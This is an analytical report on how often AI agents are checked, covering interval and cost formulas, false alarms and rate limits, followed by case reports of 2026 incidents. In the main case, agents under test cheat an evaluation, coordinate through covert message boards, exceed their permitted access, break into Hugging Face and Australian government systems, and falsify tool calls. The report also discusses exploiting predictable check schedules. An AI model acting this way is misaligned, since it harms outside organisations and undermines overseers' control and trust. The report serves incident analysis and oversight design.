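These chances are optimistic because the reviewer must also recognise the action as harmful. If that happens half the time, the 39% drops to 22%. The chance of both sampling and recognising a harmful action is the *p* in the formula for the wait. If an agent takes 50 harmful actions every week and a reviewer samples 1% of each week's log, *p* is at most 0.39 and the mean wait is at least two weeks, even if the reviewer recognises every harmful action in the sample.

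The chance of finding harmful actions also depends on how the reviewer draws the sample. A reviewer who picks 1% of sessions and reads each from start to finish will understand the context better. But if all 50 harmful actions took place in one session, the reviewer has a 1% chance of finding any of them, the same as for a single action.

A reviewer can choose which actions to read instead of sampling at random. In Anthropic's study of its customers' agents, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If the same share applied here, a reviewer could read all the actions that appeared irreversible, about 220 a week, in less time than a 1% random sample of 274. A reviewer who read only those would miss harm that consists of many small, reversible steps, so it makes sense to add some randomly chosen actions.

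### Looking at the present state or at the log

Some checks look at an agent's present state, such as which programs it is running and which permissions it holds. They will miss an episode that has already finished, unless it left something visible behind. If an episode lasts *d* hours and checks are *T* hours apart, with *d* less than *T*, the chance that a check takes place during the episode is *d*/*T*. A daily check has an 8% chance of coinciding with a two-hour episode, and an hourly check has a 0.8% chance of coinciding with a 30-second episode.

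A log that the agent can't alter keeps a record of finished episodes, but reading it afterwards doesn't change the number of actions in an episode, which is λ*d* however often anyone reads the log. The formula λ(*T*/2 + *r*) applies only when the episode would have continued past the halt. Even an intrusion as long as July's would fit entirely between two weekly checks 36% of the time.

Even after an agent has finished a harmful action, finding it quickly can limit the damage. If the agent leaked a password, the company can change the password before someone uses it. If the agent overwrote a file, the company may be able to restore an old copy before the backup expires. More frequent log reviews shorten the time between the leak or overwrite and its discovery.

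### Choosing an interval from costs

Checks cost money, so there is a point beyond which more of them aren't worth it. Let *c* be the cost of one check, μ the number of harmful episodes that begin per hour, and ℓ the loss for each hour that an episode goes undetected. Checks then cost *c*/*T* per hour. Episodes begin at a rate of μ and wait *T*/2 on average, so undetected harm costs μℓ*T*/2 per hour:

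Cost per hour = *c*/*T* + μℓ*T*/2

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

*T* = √(2*c*/(μℓ))

For example, suppose a check costs $50, an hour of undetected harm costs $1,000, and one harmful episode occurs per 1,000 hours of operation (μ = 0.001). The best interval between checks is then 10 hours, at which checks and undetected harm each cost an average of $5 per hour of operation. If an hour of undetected harm costs a hundred times as much, the best interval falls only tenfold, to one hour, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of that cost.

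This is a simple case of a model that Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. Kaio and Osaki describe it as having a fixed cost per inspection, a loss for each unit of time that a failure stays hidden, and a risk of failure that can change over time. Their own approximation leads to the square-root formula when the risk is constant. The best interval changes with the risk, so if an agent is four times as likely to go wrong in the week after a model update, the company should check it twice as often that week.

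The interval can be moderately wrong without raising the cost much. In the example, checking every five hours or every 20 hours costs a total of $12.50 an hour, 25% more than the minimum, whereas checking weekly costs about $84 an hour. Kaio and Osaki found something similar in an example where the risk of failure rises with age. They compared an optimal schedule with three simpler approximations, and the worst of these cost less than 0.5% more than the optimum.

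In practice, μ is the hardest number to find. A company that has run an agent for three months without noticing an incident can't tell whether μ is low or its checks are poor. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (Keller, 1974) also gives a minimax solution for an unknown probability of failure, meaning a schedule that minimizes the worst-case cost. A rougher approach is to calculate *T* for a low and a high guess of μ. If the guesses differ by a factor of 100, the intervals differ by only a factor of 10, and that range may be narrow enough to rule out weekly checks.

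When checks can miss problems, the best interval *T* shortens to √(*c*/(μℓ(1/*p* − 1/2))). If *p* is 0.5, it falls from 10 hours to 5.8. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives an exact solution for checks that can miss a failure and take time to carry out.

Response time doesn't affect the best interval, because it adds the same cost, μℓ*r*, whatever *T* is, but that cost can be the largest. When an undetected hour costs $100,000, hourly checks and the losses while waiting for them cost a total of $100 an hour, while a four-hour response adds $400 an hour (assuming that losses continue at the same rate until the halt). A company that optimises only its checks would therefore miss most of the possible savings.

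Checks may not be worth their cost. If every episode ends by itself after four hours and each undetected hour costs $1,000, never checking costs an average of $4 per hour of operation. No schedule of checks brings the total below that, because checks frequent enough to interrupt many episodes cost more than they save. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a general rule for this decision based on the penalty costs and the likelihood of detecting an existing failure. That rule wouldn't be enough to decide whether to check an agent, since a check can also lead to repairs and show what to prevent next time.

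### Fixed or random check times

A fixed schedule is predictable, which could help an agent, or a person misusing it, avoid the checks. Whether checking at random times is better depends on whether anyone exploits that predictability.

A drawback of checking at random times is that the average wait for the next check is longer. Suppose that checks average one a day but that each is equally likely to come at any moment, regardless of when the last one was. Some gaps will be much longer than a day, and an episode is more likely to begin in one of those. The mean wait from the start of an episode to the next check is therefore 24 hours, compared with 12 hours for evenly spaced checks. At 163 actions an hour, the extra 12 hours give the agent time for nearly 2,000 more actions.

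People can't avoid random checks by timing misuse around them. If misuse lasts six hours and begins at a random time, an evenly spaced daily check that looks only at the present state has a 25% chance of falling within it. That chance drops to zero if someone starts the misuse right after a check. Random checks of the same kind, averaging one a day, have a 22% chance in both cases.

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator that inspects the quality of a firm's product. They conclude that periodic reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections are best when it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard. When both matter, the best policy is to wait a fixed period without inspections, then inspect some firms and leave the rest to random inspections.

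An agent that malfunctions resembles the first case, because its failures aren't timed around the checks. An employee who uses an agent to copy confidential files, knowing that the security team reads the logs on Mondays, resembles the second. An agent that works out the schedule by itself is harder to classify, because the model assumes a firm that values its reputation.

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, analyse a game in which an attacker and a defender pay to take control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Neither can see who controls it until they make a move. If the attacker gets no feedback during the game, evenly spaced moves from a random starting point beat any other schedule that draws its intervals independently at the same average rate. But if the attacker learns when the defender last moved, even spacing works badly, because the attacker can move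 immediately afterwards. Random intervals then do better, and in the paper's experiments a fixed pause followed by a random wait did better still. A move in this game takes back control, so it is more like replacing a password than reading a log.

For most companies, a reasonable compromise would be to keep evenly spaced checks and add a few at random. The evenly spaced checks limit how long an accident can go unnoticed, and the random ones make it risky to rely on the timetable.

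### The cost of examining every action

Software that examines every action removes the interval between checks, but it also produces false alarms. At 163 actions an hour each, 256 agents take about a million actions a day. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises about 1,000 false alerts a day. If it also raises nine true alerts, they make up about 0.9% of all alerts that day.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation before AI agents existed. He assumed a network with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that left ten records each. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector never missed an intrusion. At 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds would be real. Reducing the detector's success rate from 100%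 to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters much more. Axelsson believed that staff would soon learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong, but he didn't test this.

At five minutes per alert, the 1,009 alerts would take 84 hours of work a day, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. Suppose the company has enough staff to review 200 alerts a day, and they choose which ones at random. Each true alert has a 20% chance of being reviewed. If all nine true alerts come from the same episode, the sampling formula gives an 86% chance that someone opens at least one, though that person still has to recognise it as true after reading dozens of false ones.

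Software can reduce the queue by combining related alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that a language model sorted its security signals and that correlating them revealed the July compromise. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that include a waiting time before responding, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. A company might, for example, wait for a second warning about the same agent before it investigates, which would remove many false alarms but give the agent more time.

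Any such wait, and any backlog in the queue, becomes part of *r*. A four-hour backlog lets an agent take as many actions, on average, as an eight-hour gap between checks. At the same error rate, a single agent taking 163 actions an hour would cause about four false alerts a day, so examining every action is much easier for a company with few agents. How often real monitors miss harmful actions or raise false alarms has to be measured.

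### When harm doesn't follow the number of actions

The formulas count actions, and the cost calculation assumes that each undetected hour is equally expensive, so neither reliably measures harm. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions in the July intrusion failed and "went nowhere". One of its employees also said that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was a simulation, because the agent had set an option that shows what a command would do without carrying it out. Together, the failed attempts helped the agent find a way in, but it would be wrong to count all 17,600 actions as harms.

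An agent can also do all of its harm almost immediately. If it publishes a customer database in its first ten minutes, a check five hours later is hardly better than one the next day. When a single action does irreversible harm, reducing *T* and *r* limits only what the agent does afterwards.

In other cases, harm accelerates. An agent that starts copies of itself, each of which does the same, may double its rate of harm every four hours. After a day, λ would be 64 times its original value, so far more harm would occur in the last few hours before a check than in the first few. The average rate then greatly understates the harm possible during a long gap.

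It is better to do the calculation separately for each kind of action. An agent that reads thousands of public web pages and makes two payments an hour needs one estimate for the pages and another for the payments. With daily checks and a four-hour response, it would make an average of 32 payments before the halt. Multiplying that by the largest permitted payment gives a finance director an upper limit on the average amount paid before the halt.

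### Rate limits, expiring credentials and checks before the action

Besides checking more often, which reduces *T*, a company can change the other quantities in the formula.

A rate limit caps λ. With a limit of 20 actions an hour, daily checks and a four-hour response, the agent can take 320 actions on average, down from 2,610. A cap that low would make many agents useless, so it makes more sense to limit only risky actions, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders. The limit could also change with the estimated risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually estimates how risky an AI system has become and adjusts which data, hardware and models it may use.

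A quota that resets only after a check would be stricter. Suppose the agent may issue 100 refunds between reviews. If the reviewer is ill on Monday, the agent stops once it has issued 100, however long *T* is.

Expiring credentials limit how long the agent can act, even if nobody notices a problem. If its access ends after *E* hours and it has no other way in, it can take at most λ*E* actions, or λ(*T* + *r*) if that is smaller. With access that lasts eight hours from Friday at 18:00, the agent can take about 1,300 actions over the weekend instead of 10,300. This limit holds only if renewal requires a check. Many systems renew credentials automatically, which lets an agent that has gone wrong keep acting.

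van Dijk and colleagues also recommend changing credentials and resetting machines often, because a defender who can do so cheaply may make an attack not worth its cost. That argument depends on the attacker having to pay to get back in. It is weaker for a malfunctioning agent that the company itself restarts every morning with the same instructions.

Suppose a check before each action blocks harmful attempts with probability 0.95, independently of one another. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time, but an agent that can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). If the control also suspends the agent after the first blocked attempt, the chance falls back to 5%, because the agent can succeed only if its first attempt gets through. However, every false alarm then stops the agent's work until someone reviews the alarm.

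## Case report of the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Its models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and many agents looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions or other material from the test.

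OpenAI had deployed the agents and could read their reasoning and stop them, while Hugging Face saw only what reached its own systems. Each company therefore had its own chances to notice the problem and its own delays. Times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's report unless another source is named.

### OpenAI's warnings before the intrusion

The first signs came during training. Agents could download software from an internal package server, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate were communicating through the server. At 18:24 on 26 May, agents used the server to gain internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have.

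A team at OpenAI noticed message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access around that time. The technical report doesn't explain whom the team told or whether anyone considered stopping the agents. OpenAI didn't open a security incident until 40 days later.

The next warning was an automated alert. On Friday 26 June at 20:15, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package server. On Saturday, less than 28 hours later, a security tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the run and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

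OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps the staff expected a test of attacking skills to produce traffic that looked like an attack. They had received the alert, investigated it and correctly identified much of what was happening, so with more frequent monitoring they would only have learned the same facts a few hours sooner.

The agents kept working until their traffic overloaded the package server late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50. This time, responders found that someone had taken over the server as an administrator. They shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after OpenAI opened the incident.

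The quick response didn't last. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The response dealt with a compromised server, and testing resumed on 7 July although no one had addressed why the agents had compromised it.

### The three days before the breach

Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July. The earliest test runs examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) had started about three hours before. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The breach of Hugging Face began at 04:38 on 11 July, so OpenAI had about 76 hours after the agents regained access to prevent it.

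Agents started another message board, the main one in this incident, at about 23:00 on 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. Anyone who opened the board on the morning of 9 July would have seen these messages between agents that should have had no contact.

OpenAI already had software that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published alongside the technical report, says this software covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. OpenAI had also left off its safeguards for models that work for long periods, which it published the same week it disclosed the incident, so that this test could measure the models' full abilities.

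Checking the right records once a day would have been enough to prevent the breach. Even if the check had come 24 hours after the agents regained internet access, and the response had taken another four hours, OpenAI would have halted them at about 04:00 on 9 July, two days before the breach. A weekly check at a random time, with the same four-hour response, would have had a 43% chance of preventing it. Both estimates assume that the reviewer would have recognised the danger and stopped the run, which the responders on 27 June did not do.

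### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face had less evidence to act on before the breach. On 10 July, agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The agents also requested access to private datasets, and Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents' requests as coming from bots. A popular website presumably rejects many bots, so these rejections alone were weak evidence of an attack.

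At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent first obtained confidential information from one of Hugging Face's production servers. By 05:04, working credentials from Hugging Face's systems were on the agents' message board. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

An immediate alert at 04:38 would probably not have stopped the agents from sharing those first credentials, because they did so within 26 minutes. But even with a four-hour response, Hugging Face could have cut off access by 08:38, more than seven hours before the first command, and prevented most of the intrusion.

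It is less clear when Hugging Face's automated sorting of security signals revealed the attack. In its disclosure of Thursday 16 July, the company writes only that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Wijk and colleagues report that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, and the last action its investigators recovered was at 14:14 that day.

The last recovered action came 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first disclosure of confidential information. If Hugging Face's "this week" starts on Monday, the detection delay was at least 43 of those hours and the time to halt was at most about 14. If it includes Sunday, the detection delay could have been shorter and the time to halt longer.

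Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that an alert may have gone unread for a time that weekend, though the company may have made the change only as a precaution. Its disclosure doesn't show how much of the delay came before the software flagged the attack and how much after.

The attack had already slowed before Monday. At about 01:30 on Sunday, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Neither company has claimed that it stopped the agents then. Without the interruption, the agents could have done considerably more before Hugging Face locked them out.

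### How OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On Sunday 19 July at 12:03, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server. The alert concerned agents from a separate test, which used a different internal model and were attacking OpenAI's own systems. It was not directly related to the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI discovered its part in that intrusion only because it investigated these attacks.

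Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. When the alert came, it was 05:03 on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, which may explain some of the delay. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created an administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next day.

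On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Each company had evidence that the other needed to understand the incident.

OpenAI therefore made the connection about nine days after the breach began and a week after Hugging Face ended it. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact.

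Stopping the test runs also didn't stop every copy of the models involved. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, but it found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

### Reconciling the counts and durations

Published accounts of the intrusion differ on the number of actions. Hugging Face's first disclosure refers to "many thousands" and "tens of thousands" of actions, and to a log of more than 17,000 events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the highest of these. Hugging Face's later technical timeline gives about 17,600 recovered actions, which is consistent with the log. Because investigators counted only the actions they could recover, the true number may be higher.

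The durations differ because only some of them include activity outside Hugging Face's own systems. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from the agents' logs on an outside computing service, according to an excerpt that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The same excerpt gives the time inside Hugging Face's own systems as roughly two and a half days, which matches the 57.6 hours between the first disclosure of confidential information and the last recovered action. The "weekend" in the first disclosure is a looser description of the same period.

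In the daily counts that noze takes from the company's timeline, 4,914 of the actions, or 28%, happened on 9 and 10 July, before the breach. Hugging Face could not observe those that never touched its systems, so at most the roughly 12,700 actions from 11 July onwards are relevant to judging its monitoring.

Using OpenAI's records, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the others had probably finished before the attack started. Of 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part.

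The 17,600 recorded actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents. The agents must have done more than that, because most of their transcripts are extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Hugging Face's log records only what passed through one outside service, so the average of 163 actions an hour used in the earlier calculations underestimates how fast the whole group worked.

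The agents also exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of about 580 an hour. Nobody could have read them all as they appeared, but a reviewer wouldn't have needed to, because the board's existence was already a clear warning.

### Which delays continuous monitoring could have removed

An alert can be missing because nothing examined the activity or because the check missed the problem. Continuous monitoring can help in the first case. It helps much less when someone has received an alert and decided not to act, which is a failure of triage or escalation (passing a problem to someone with the authority to deal with it).

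| Company | Start | End | Delay | Could continuous monitoring have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents gain unintended internet access, 26 May | Security incident opened, 5 July | 40 days | Very little; a team noticed at around the start |
| OpenAI | Alert about the ExploitGym run, 27 June | Security incident opened, 5 July | 8 days | No; staff investigated and let the run continue |
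| OpenAI | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert about the package server, 19 July | 11.5 days | Yes, if it had covered these tests |
| Hugging Face | First confidential information disclosed, 11 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 57.6 hours | Possibly; the time of the first alert is unclear |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | Connection with its own agents, 20 July | About 4 days | Yes, if it had flagged the agents' use of Hugging Face |
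| OpenAI | Alert about the package server, 19 July | Responders begin stopping the tests, 19 July | 5.6 hours | No; this was time to halt |

Some of these periods overlap, so adding them up would count the same days twice.

The 11.5-day period is the strongest argument for continuous monitoring because it includes the whole intrusion into Hugging Face. For most of that time, OpenAI was storing transcripts in which agents openly discussed attacking another company. But the main problem was still coverage, since reading those transcripts daily could have been enough to catch the intrusion.

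The 40 days are harder to blame on monitoring. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter account published the same day, it writes that they "should have". "Should have" seems right for 27 June, when responders already knew about the message board and the agents' access to other systems.

Stopping the run that day might not have been enough to prevent the July intrusion. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July, but they regained internet access soon after testing resumed. Someone also had to find out why the agents were behaving this way and keep testing paused until OpenAI had dealt with the cause.

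### What METR and Redwood Research found

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers.

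The agents' written reasoning often showed that they knew the attack went beyond their task. They made little effort to hide that reasoning, even when trying to make their actions look legitimate. This supports OpenAI's view that software reading the reasoning could have recognised the problem.

The records of the agents' actions were less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, although they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The falsified calls could have misled a reviewer who read only the list of commands.

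OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, because the investigators were reading what they understood to be the real transcripts. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record or if OpenAI doesn't count the small tests, but neither report settles the question.

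The investigation has other limits. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They caught several errors in its work and expect others remain. They also note that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were outside the agreed scope of the investigation. The investigators therefore didn't check why staff let the run continue on 27 June or whether better monitoring would have prevented the breach, and the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

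### What OpenAI changed in its monitoring

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) or evaluated on tasks that use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all work with tools. This closes the gap that left the July tests unmonitored.

OpenAI also set time limits for responding to concerning activity. Its monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds.

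Under this rule, paging staff immediately at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule's effect on the 27 June decision would have depended on what counts as a false alarm. The responders knew the activity was real, but they may have considered it an acceptable part of the test. If staff can dismiss an alert for that reason, a deadline won't help much. OpenAI says it is also writing clearer rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who can stop a run, and those may matter more than the 30-minute deadline.

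OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This is plausible because the agents regained internet access three days before the breach. But the claim is based on running monitors on past events, and OpenAI says that during the investigation it improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after an incident ought to do well on that incident. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI had published how many false alarms the monitor raises and how well it detects misbehaviour that OpenAI didn't have in mind when making the improvements.

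### What critics say remains undisclosed

Criticism of OpenAI's secrecy began before the company published its report. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Two days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to let others in the industry study the details, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

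The August report answered many of these requests with a detailed timeline, but it leaves out the reasons for the decision on 27 June and what happened after the team's observation in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its procedures affected the response.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions, so its own investigation was narrower than the one it had asked for.

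It also allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still objected to the terms, and argued that a neutral body should have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations. If companies won't agree to that voluntarily, the commenter would consider making it compulsory after serious incidents.

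The details OpenAI withheld include some figures on the size of the tests. The investigators could say only that at least tens of thousands of agents were running. Without the exact number, outsiders can't calculate what share of agents joined the message board, or estimate how many would join in a test of a different size.

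## Other incidents, from harm in seconds to discovery after months

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and tests for other organisations its models had affected. In August, it found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website on 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

Four dates make such incidents easier to compare: the first harmful action, its detection, the halt and the public disclosure. News reports often count the months until a company announces an incident, although the company may have known about it for weeks by then.

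### The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model on research questions it was supposed to answer from published statistics. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An agent had difficulty finding the answer, so it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

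Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI's security team documents it | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia, which runs the portal | By 12 August | 10 September, 02:42 | At least 29 days |
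| Email until Services Australia's staff see it | 10 September, 02:42 | 11 September, 14:12 | 35.5 hours |
| Staff see the email until they confirm the vulnerability | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
| Confirmation until the government's announcement | 15 September | 24 September | 9 days |

The breach happened around four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The elapsed time was just under 83 days.

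OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", not through an alert or a scheduled check. It began the review because of the Hugging Face incident, so the 54 days don't represent a regular monitoring interval. If Hugging Face had not noticed its own intruders, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach much later or not at all.

A daily review of the right transcripts could have revealed the breach by 20 June, three weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI might not have responded by restricting its other tests, since its staff let another run continue on 27 June after investigating an alert about it.

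Services Australia had a chance to notice too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way in (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, so the early hour alone does not explain the failure. A few refused requests would hardly stand out, but running commands on the server after a series of refusals should trigger an alert.

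OpenAI has not published when the agent stopped using the portal. The run had probably ended long before August, in which case there was no agent left to stop. Finding the breach earlier would still have helped. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and anyone else who discovered it could have used it in the 88 days after the agent did.

### A month to send an email

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Yet the email seems to have contained a significant error. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement from later in September, reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A security team that trusted the email might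 have left those credentials in use.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Early notice makes sense when the affected organisation can start its own investigation. Services Australia had the server and its logs, so it could have checked some of the facts that OpenAI spent a month validating.

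The government also relied on periodic checks. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff read once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A daily check should limit the wait to 24 hours, but the email waited for 35.5 hours, so either more than a day passed between checks or someone overlooked the email at the first one. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the inbox was prone to hoaxes, which may explain why a message from a well-known company didn't immediately cause alarm.

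The weekend then added to the delay, as staff started sorting the report on Friday afternoon but didn't begin initial validation until Monday. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Closer monitoring of agents could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's discovery, but it would have saved little of this later time.

### A second Australian case with a faster report

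On 29 September, OpenAI learned that an agent had accessed non-public fire statistics held by the National Parks and Wildlife Service in New South Wales. The company reviewed the activity for 48 hours and notified Australia's signals intelligence agency on 1 October, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*. ABC News reported the incident the next day in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

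The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* credits OpenAI's new measures with allowing it to alert the state within 48 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The company believes the access took place in June, so detection took between 91 and 120 days, longer than in the Medicare case. Notification after detection became much faster, but the total time from breach to notification was still at least 93 days.

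The review that had found the Medicare breach by 12 August evidently took another seven weeks to find this one. OpenAI may not have reached the relevant records, or it may have examined them and missed the problem. Searching old records faster would help only in the first case.

Pearlman reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may follow. If an incident from that month surfaced in October 2026, it would have gone undetected for about 11 months.

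### Breaches during tests at Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. If the first breach was in April, the public learned of it 91 to 120 days later. Detection took no longer than that and may have been much faster.

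Anthropic was responsible for monitoring these tests. A misconfiguration can weaken monitoring as well as containment, because staff who believe every target is simulated have little reason to treat an attack as an emergency and may even see it as a good result. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts, which may be how it found the three breaches. It disclosed them two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement.

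Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". That timeframe starts at discovery, so it wouldn't have helped an organisation whose breach Anthropic had not yet found.

Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. A Ukrainian news report calls this the first known case of an AI model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, but one of Anthropic's cases may have come earlier. The confirmation came three to five months after the test. Without a detection date, it is impossible to tell how much of that time went to discovering the incident and how much to disclosing it.

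### Incidents that ended within hours or days

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta gave technical advice on an internal forum. An employee followed it and exposed company and user data to engineers who had no permission to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours.

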